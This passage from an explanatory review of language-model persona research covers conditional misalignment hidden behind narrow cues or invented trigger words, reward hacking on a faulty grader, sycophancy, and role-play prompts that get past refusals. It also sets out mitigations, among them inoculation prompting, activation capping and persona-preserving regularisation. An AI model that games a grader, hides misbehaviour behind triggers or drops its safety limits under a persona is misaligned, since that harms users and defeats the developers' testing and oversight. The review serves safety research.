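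| Narrowness without the extra training | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Narrowness after matching the default's replies | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |

The effect went in the predicted direction for all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour tested. However, a model that learns to reply as if a prompt weren't there has learned to ignore that prompt, so it can hardly tie a later lesson to it. That would produce the same result without a hierarchy of personas. Also, the goblins mostly didn't spread even though the distance had nearly vanished, so something besides distance was keeping them from spreading.

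One possible explanation is the training text. Qwen3-4B wrote all the goblin answers while playing the mentor, so they were playful throughout. The mentor prompt already accounts for that playfulness, but a model trained under another prompt has to learn the playful manner as well as the goblins.

Both models are also small. In Gilg and colleagues' work on preferences, a much larger model seemed to represent its characters more separately, so a trained trait might stay with one persona more easily in that model.

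### Why ChatGPT's goblins got out

The mentor prompt in these experiments is the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When the goblin trait was trained under this sentence, it appeared almost only under that prompt, but when it was trained under OpenAI's longer version, it appeared throughout ChatGPT.

The findings conflict partly because OpenAI compared proportional increases, while Zhao and colleagues compared percentage points. In the earlier example, where the odds tripled everywhere, the rate rose by about five percentage points in playful conversations and by 0.06 percentage points in ordinary ones. The trait would count as confined under the narrowness score, but on a service with as many users as ChatGPT, the smaller increase would still mean a great many more mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations.

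The training method may also matter. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their goblin models on written examples, while OpenAI used rewards. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty grader, the model cheated in 49.8% of answers under its training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. But the training prompt described an expert programmer, who is probably closer to the default assistant than a goblin-loving mentor is, so the persona changed along with the training method. Training the same behaviour under the same prompt, once with examples and once with rewards, would show whether the method matters. Reusing a model's answers as training data, which Zhao and colleagues did not test, could explain the rest of the difference from OpenAI's result. They also propose a training penalty, persona-preserving regularisation,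 to prevent such spread.

### Training on a role without the prompt that called for it

Sometimes a developer wants a trait to spread. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved its models' alignment more broadly. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) aimed to replace the default assistant's whole character. They trained three small models to take on 11 personas, including a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and a malicious one.

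The method begins with about ten first-person statements, such as a humorous assistant's claim that it finds levity in serious subjects. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of questions with these statements in its system prompt, and the smaller model answers the same questions without them. Direct preference optimisation then trains the smaller model to favour the larger model's answers over its own, so that it learns to give such answers without the system prompt. Afterwards it writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and trains on those as well.

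To test whether the default had changed, Maiya and colleagues told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. A classifier tried to identify the persona from the answer. Models given a persona only through a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models mostly kept their new character. In a harder test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". The classifier scored 0.86 to 0.95 (1 is perfect) for the fully trained models and 0.66 to 0.84 for versions trained without the reflections and conversations.

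The training also affected traits that the statements didn't mention. The researchers had each model repeatedly choose which of two traits to display, from a list of about 150, and ranked the traits by how often it chose them. Traits opposed to the new persona fell in the ranking as the desired ones rose. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three were trained to be loving. Developers who train on similar descriptions of a good character may therefore end up with similar assistants, whatever models they start from.

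These tests show that the sarcastic persona became the default. None of them had the assistant play another character, such as a gentle innkeeper, so it is unclear how much of the sarcasm would carry over.

The same kind of training can accidentally move a character into the assistant. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to stop models from siding with every user who asks for personal advice. A model names the people affected by the user's conduct, writes ten possible replies, and judges which replies each of those people would find acceptable. The method then trains on pairs of replies, preferring those that everyone accepts to those that someone vetoes.

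The models flattered users much less, but some began to reply as if they were a person in the user's story. When a user described a quarrel, for example, the model might reply as if it had been hurt itself. With Qwen3-8B, this happened in 26.7% of replies to users who said they planned to do something harmful, and in 3.4% of replies to general requests for advice.

The method itself suggests a cause. To get a varied set of replies, the researchers had the model write some of them from the affected people's points of view. These replies could win the comparison, and the model then trained on them as answers to the user's original message, without the instruction that had called for the other viewpoint. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect the training objective, which has two parts:

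loss = preference loss − α × (average log-probability of each token in the preferred reply).

The first part only pushes the preferred reply above the rejected one. The second makes the preferred reply's wording more likely, including its voice. In a separate set of trials on general advice, role confusion rose from 0.6% at α = 0 to 1.8% at α = 0.5 and 12.9% at α = 0.8. This fits both explanations, because a larger α would also strengthen the effect of any reply written in the wrong voice. Removing those replies from the pool would show whether they caused the confusion.

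Another round of training that favored replies in an assistant's voice cut role confusion to 4.9% and 0.6%. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins could have spread in a similar way if developers reused answers from the Nerdy persona without its prompt, but OpenAI does not say whether they kept the prompt.

### Misalignment behind a cue

A trait can also stay confined when training uses no system prompt. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored on a road trip. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when asked about boredom on a fishing trip. The researchers call this *conditional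 misalignment*. A narrow cue triggers behaviour as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment, covering subjects far from cookery.

They found a much larger effect by mixing insecure code with harmless chats. The cue here was a system prompt that asked for the answer as a piece of Python text:

| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
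| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Making harmless chats 10% of the training data kept the misalignment out of nearly all ordinary answers, which the persona hierarchy model doesn't easily explain. The insecure code came from the default assistant, so under that model the misalignment should have spread, as it does when the training data contain only insecure code. The regression model of Clarke and colleagues, in which modern bird names tied an old-fashioned persona to a user called Michael, explains the result better. The harmless chats show the default assistant without the trait, so training ties the trait to whatever distinguishes the harmful examples, in this case code. How far a trait spreads would then depend on the contrasts in the training data as well as on how close the persona is to the default.

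Adding the harmless chats afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the cue, about ten times the rate without the cue. That is still a large improvement, and most of the remaining misalignment came from two of the eight questions.

Some cues are much harder to predict than code or fish, which a tester could guess from the training data. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. The system prompt during training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, seven of the ten resulting models gave their name as Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without it. When tested with the prompt, the models trained on it gave that name in nearly every answer.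 They also gave it in a substantial share of answers when instructed never to adopt an unexpected character, so a developer who added that instruction as a safeguard could have triggered the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a cue that is even harder to guess, an invented word from the model's training. The model scored close to the maximum on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness when the system prompt contained this word, and low on all three otherwise.

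Even when a test includes a cue that triggers the trait, averaging across prompts can hide its effect. Zhao and colleagues' narrowest goblin models had an average rate of 0.4% under other prompts. Over 15 prompts, that could mean 0.4% under each, or 6% under one and 0% under the rest.

Testing on ordinary conversations can also miss misbehavior that depends on a rare cue. Suppose the cue occurs in one conversation in a thousand and the model misbehaves in a quarter of those. The overall rate is 0.025%, so a developer who checks a thousand random conversations has a 78% chance of finding nothing wrong. In a service with ten million conversations a day, the model would misbehave in about 2,500 of them.

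## Ways to keep characters apart and what they cost

A developer can reduce leakage by changing the text a model reads, its activations while it writes, or its weights through training. Each method stops some kinds of leakage but not others. Most also weaken something the developer wants to keep, such as a convincing villain or a useful skill.

### A separate context for each character

The surest way to keep a secret from a character is to call the model separately for each character and leave out whatever that character hasn't seen or heard. At the inn, the constable's input would contain the thief's spoken lines but not the note about the silver. As long as the thief's lines stay the same, changing where the silver is doesn't change the constable's input. The model must then compute the same probabilities for the constable's next action, so this method meets the test of separation exactly.

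This guarantee depends on the program that builds the inputs, which has to work out who heard the thief mutter about the millstone. A mistake can let a secret through, as when Sotopia's original software sent one shared observation to every agent. A language model that summarises events for each character has read everything and may leak the secret itself. The "You do not know" lists in *ANIMASK* also undo the separation by putting the forbidden facts back into the prompt.

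Giving each character a separate context takes more computing power. If five characters hear a line, the network has to process it five times, but in a single script it would process it once.

Private instructions also can't remove what the characters share through the model's weights, such as general knowledge and the default assistant's habits. A constable in 1790 may still ask for fingerprints, though police didn't use them yet, and the customers who began to talk like hotel clerks did so despite having private instructions.

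### Holding the assistant in place

*Activation capping*, a method from *The Assistant Axis*, works on the activations. It sets a minimum for the model's score along the axis and corrects the activations only when the score falls below it:

new activations = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0).

Here *h* is the activations at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, *h* · *v* is the score, and *τ* is the minimum score. Suppose *τ* is 5. If the score is 7, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the score is 3, the smaller of −2 and 0 is −2, so the program adds 2 × *v* and raises the score to 5.

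The researchers capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The minimum score that worked best was close to the default assistant's average. On 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful persona with a harmful question, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

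The researchers chose the layers and the minimum using these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts. Harmful response rates originally ranged from 65% to 89%, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly 26% to 36% of responses harmful.

Capping mainly keeps other characters' traits out of the assistant. In one conversation, Qwen began to encourage a user's delusion that they had discovered a new kind of mind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and no longer encouraged the delusion.

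How much capping harms role-play is less clear, because the researchers ran no role-play benchmark. In the conversation with the information broker, capped Qwen still accepted the role but refused the user's unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A developer worried about misuse would want this, but a novelist would find it hard to write a convincing criminal this way. Capping could also make harmless characters far from the assistant, such as ghosts and bards, less convincing. Running the villain benchmark of Yi and colleagues with and without capping would measure part of this harm.

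A developer could turn capping off for fiction, but users who want harmful answers often present their requests as role-play. Capping also leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can behave as before whenever it runs without the cap.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

A developer has to change the training to keep a bad trait from reaching the assistant. Nadaf did this by removing a persona subspace during fine-tuning, but the model then also failed to learn its training task. A simpler method is *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model.

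*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) first demonstrated this with harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and capital letters. When the system prompt during training was "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

The persona selection model explains this the same way it explains why training on insecure code has a weaker effect when the code was requested for a course. If the system prompt is "You are a malicious, evil assistant", any character that follows instructions might write insecure code, so training on the example should hardly change the default assistant.

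An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B partly supports the idea that the model's expectations about a character matter. Tan and colleagues trained the model to answer in capitals as Alice and in Spanish as Bob, then fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals. During fine-tuning, the prompt "You are Bob" kept the model from picking up Spanish as a general habit about as well as a prompt that mentioned Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

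Inoculation with the "malicious, evil" prompt greatly reduced the emergent misalignment that GPT-4.1 showed after training on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes in art. The training changed the assistant's wider character much less, but without the prompt the models still showed the narrow behaviour they had trained on, such as writing insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on smaller open models from the Qwen, Mixtral, Llama and Gemma families. It reduced reward hacking, sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In four of five cases, the instructions that most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training also tended to inoculate best, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction produced the behaviour, probably because the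 base model didn't follow instructions.

Wording can matter a great deal. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Inoculation also made two of the six models tested more likely to misbehave when a user asked them to.

Suppressing a habit doesn't necessarily teach a model a better one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested inoculated models on a rebuilt version of the mathematics test and found that they rarely corrected a user's false answer.

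### Whether inoculation removes a trait or hides it

Inoculation can tie a trait to its training prompt, a form of conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt, then tested it with other system prompts. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers even when the prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so with that prompt.

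In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke found signs across seven experiments that models link the traits they learn to the training prompt. Varying the prompt's wording across examples can weaken this link, but then both the wanted and the unwanted traits appear more often in ordinary use.

Less of the trait remains after training on some kinds of data. In the trivia experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, when GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had written itself, prompts with a similar or opposite meaning to the training prompt caused no misalignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including another model's reasoning in the training data reduced misalignment under the training prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. Empty reasoning markers alone reduced it to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself can't explain the whole improvement.

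*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* offers some evidence that inoculation does more than hide a trait. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%. Part of this protection remained when the inoculation prompt was present, which would be surprising if the prompt had simply become a trigger for the trait.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tried to make the trigger harder to set off by accident. Before post-training, researchers trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents about AIs that misbehaved only in a mode with an invented name. They then trained it on risky advice while telling it that it was in that mode. Outside the mode, its average rate of broad misalignment was 17%, compared with 41% for a model that wasn't trained on the documents. But telling the model it was in "quarantine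 mode", without using the invented name, raised the rate to 37%. Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced broad misalignment about as much and was better at preventing the risky advice itself.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small, removable set of extra weights added to a model. The researchers train one adapter to produce the unwanted trait, freeze it, and train a second on the real task while the first is still attached. Because the first already supplies the trait, training pushes the second less strongly to learn it. The researchers then discard the first adapter.

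Nine experiments compared the methods on models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. On average, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than inoculation prompting but preserved wanted traits less well, though the uncertainty was large. The adapter also worked for hate speech, where inoculation prompting failed because the model refused to produce any on request.

In three experiments, models trained with inoculation prompting showed the bad trait again when given prompts that negated or resembled the inoculation prompt, but models trained with the basic adapter did not. An automated search for other triggers in the models trained with the basic adapter also found no clear increase over the original model. This is better evidence that the trait is gone, although no search can cover every prompt. Versions of the adapter that preserved more of the wanted traits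 had more hidden triggers.

### Penalising changes to the default assistant

*Persona-preserving regularisation*, the training penalty that Zhao and colleagues propose, lets a model change under one prompt while discouraging changes under another. They usually train under one system prompt and use the default assistant, with no system prompt, as the reference:

loss = task loss under the training prompt + *w* × *D* under the reference prompt.

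*D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's replies have moved from the original's, and *w* sets the strength of the penalty. In reinforcement learning,

*D* = average of ln(new probability of a reply / original probability),

taken over replies from the new model.

Suppose that, under the reference prompt, the original model cheats on 1% of programming problems and the new one cheats on 50%. If we consider only whether each reply cheats, the penalty is

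0.5 × ln(0.50 / 0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.50 / 0.99) ≈ 1.61.

If the new model instead raises its share of correct answers from 40% to 45%, the same calculation gives about 0.005. The penalty therefore strongly discourages behaviour the original assistant almost never showed, but allows modest improvements in what it could already do. Under the training prompt, the new model can cheat every time without penalty.

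The penalty doesn't directly cover any other prompt, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether its effect would spread to them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B under "You are a helpful assistant", using a version of the penalty that averages over the original model's replies. Qwen's rate of mentioning goblins fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under other prompts and stayed high, at 61%, under the training prompt. Llama's rate of reward hacking under other prompts fell from 87.1% to 24.5%, so a good deal of the reward hacking still spread.

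This would suit a company that wants goblins in only one of its chatbot's personalities. It is riskier if the trait is harmful, because the model still has it. In the experiment with risky financial advice, the penalty cut Llama's misalignment under other prompts to between 2% and 5%, but left it at 60% to 69% under the training prompts.

The results were different in the reinforcement learning experiment with the faulty grader, where Qwen3-4B could earn full marks by writing its own test that always passed. Zhao and colleagues measured cheating and accuracy under the training prompt and three others:

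| Training method | Reward hacking, range over four prompts (%) | Accuracy, average over four prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 39.5 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42–55 | 44.0 |
| With inoculation prompting | 23–45 | 39.1 |
| With a standard penalty on all changes | 0 | 40.3 |
| With persona-preserving regularisation | 0–0.2 | 44.2 |

The standard penalty prevented cheating but also prevented most of the improvement in accuracy. Persona-preserving regularisation kept the improvement. Inoculation prompting did badly on both cheating and accuracy, perhaps because its prompt described the loophole, which made the model more likely to try it during training.

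Cheating nearly disappeared even under the training prompt, where the new penalty doesn't apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try cheating under any prompt, so it rarely received the reward that would have taught it to cheat. If so, the model barely learned the trait, and there was little to suppress. A further test supports this explanation. When a prompt explained the loophole and told the model to use it, the model cheated 7.6% of the time with the weakest penalty tested, and less with stronger ones.

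The result comes from one small model, one loophole and three training runs. The penalty may also hinder useful changes that are new to the assistant, since it discourages good and bad departures alike. A similar penalty performed worst among the methods Riché and colleagues compared. Their models had to learn a new habit, such as answering in French, and use it everywhere. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the model only had to get better at programming, which it could already do.

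### Limits that every character should share

Complete separation would be dangerous. If only the default assistant refused to help with harmful acts, a user could get around the refusal by asking for another character. This already happens to a large extent. In *The Assistant Axis*, models without a persona gave harmful answers to 0.5% to 4.5% of questions, far fewer than when they played harmful roles.

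A safety limit can interfere with harmless roles. HER-32B, for example, refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability. One way to set the limit is to consider what a reply would let someone do outside the story. A fictional thief can keep stolen silver, lie to a constable and threaten an innkeeper without hurting anyone real. But if he gives the user a working recipe for poison, it is as dangerous as the same recipe from the assistant.

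A test of safe role-play needs scenes where a character's choice should depend on his persona, such as a thief deciding what to do with some silver. It also needs scenes where the user asks for a dangerous recipe and the model should give the same answer whichever character is speaking. A model that does well only on the first kind is unsafe, and one that does well only on the second may make every villain behave like the assistant.

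The persona hierarchy model suggests training safety limits into the default assistant, because traits learned there spread more widely. This may not be enough, since a system prompt could make the original Qwen3-4B accept most harmful requests. Developers could also train refusals under many personas, including villains. They would need to be careful with persona-preserving regularisation, because a penalty that keeps goblins in one personality could also confine a new safety rule to that personality.
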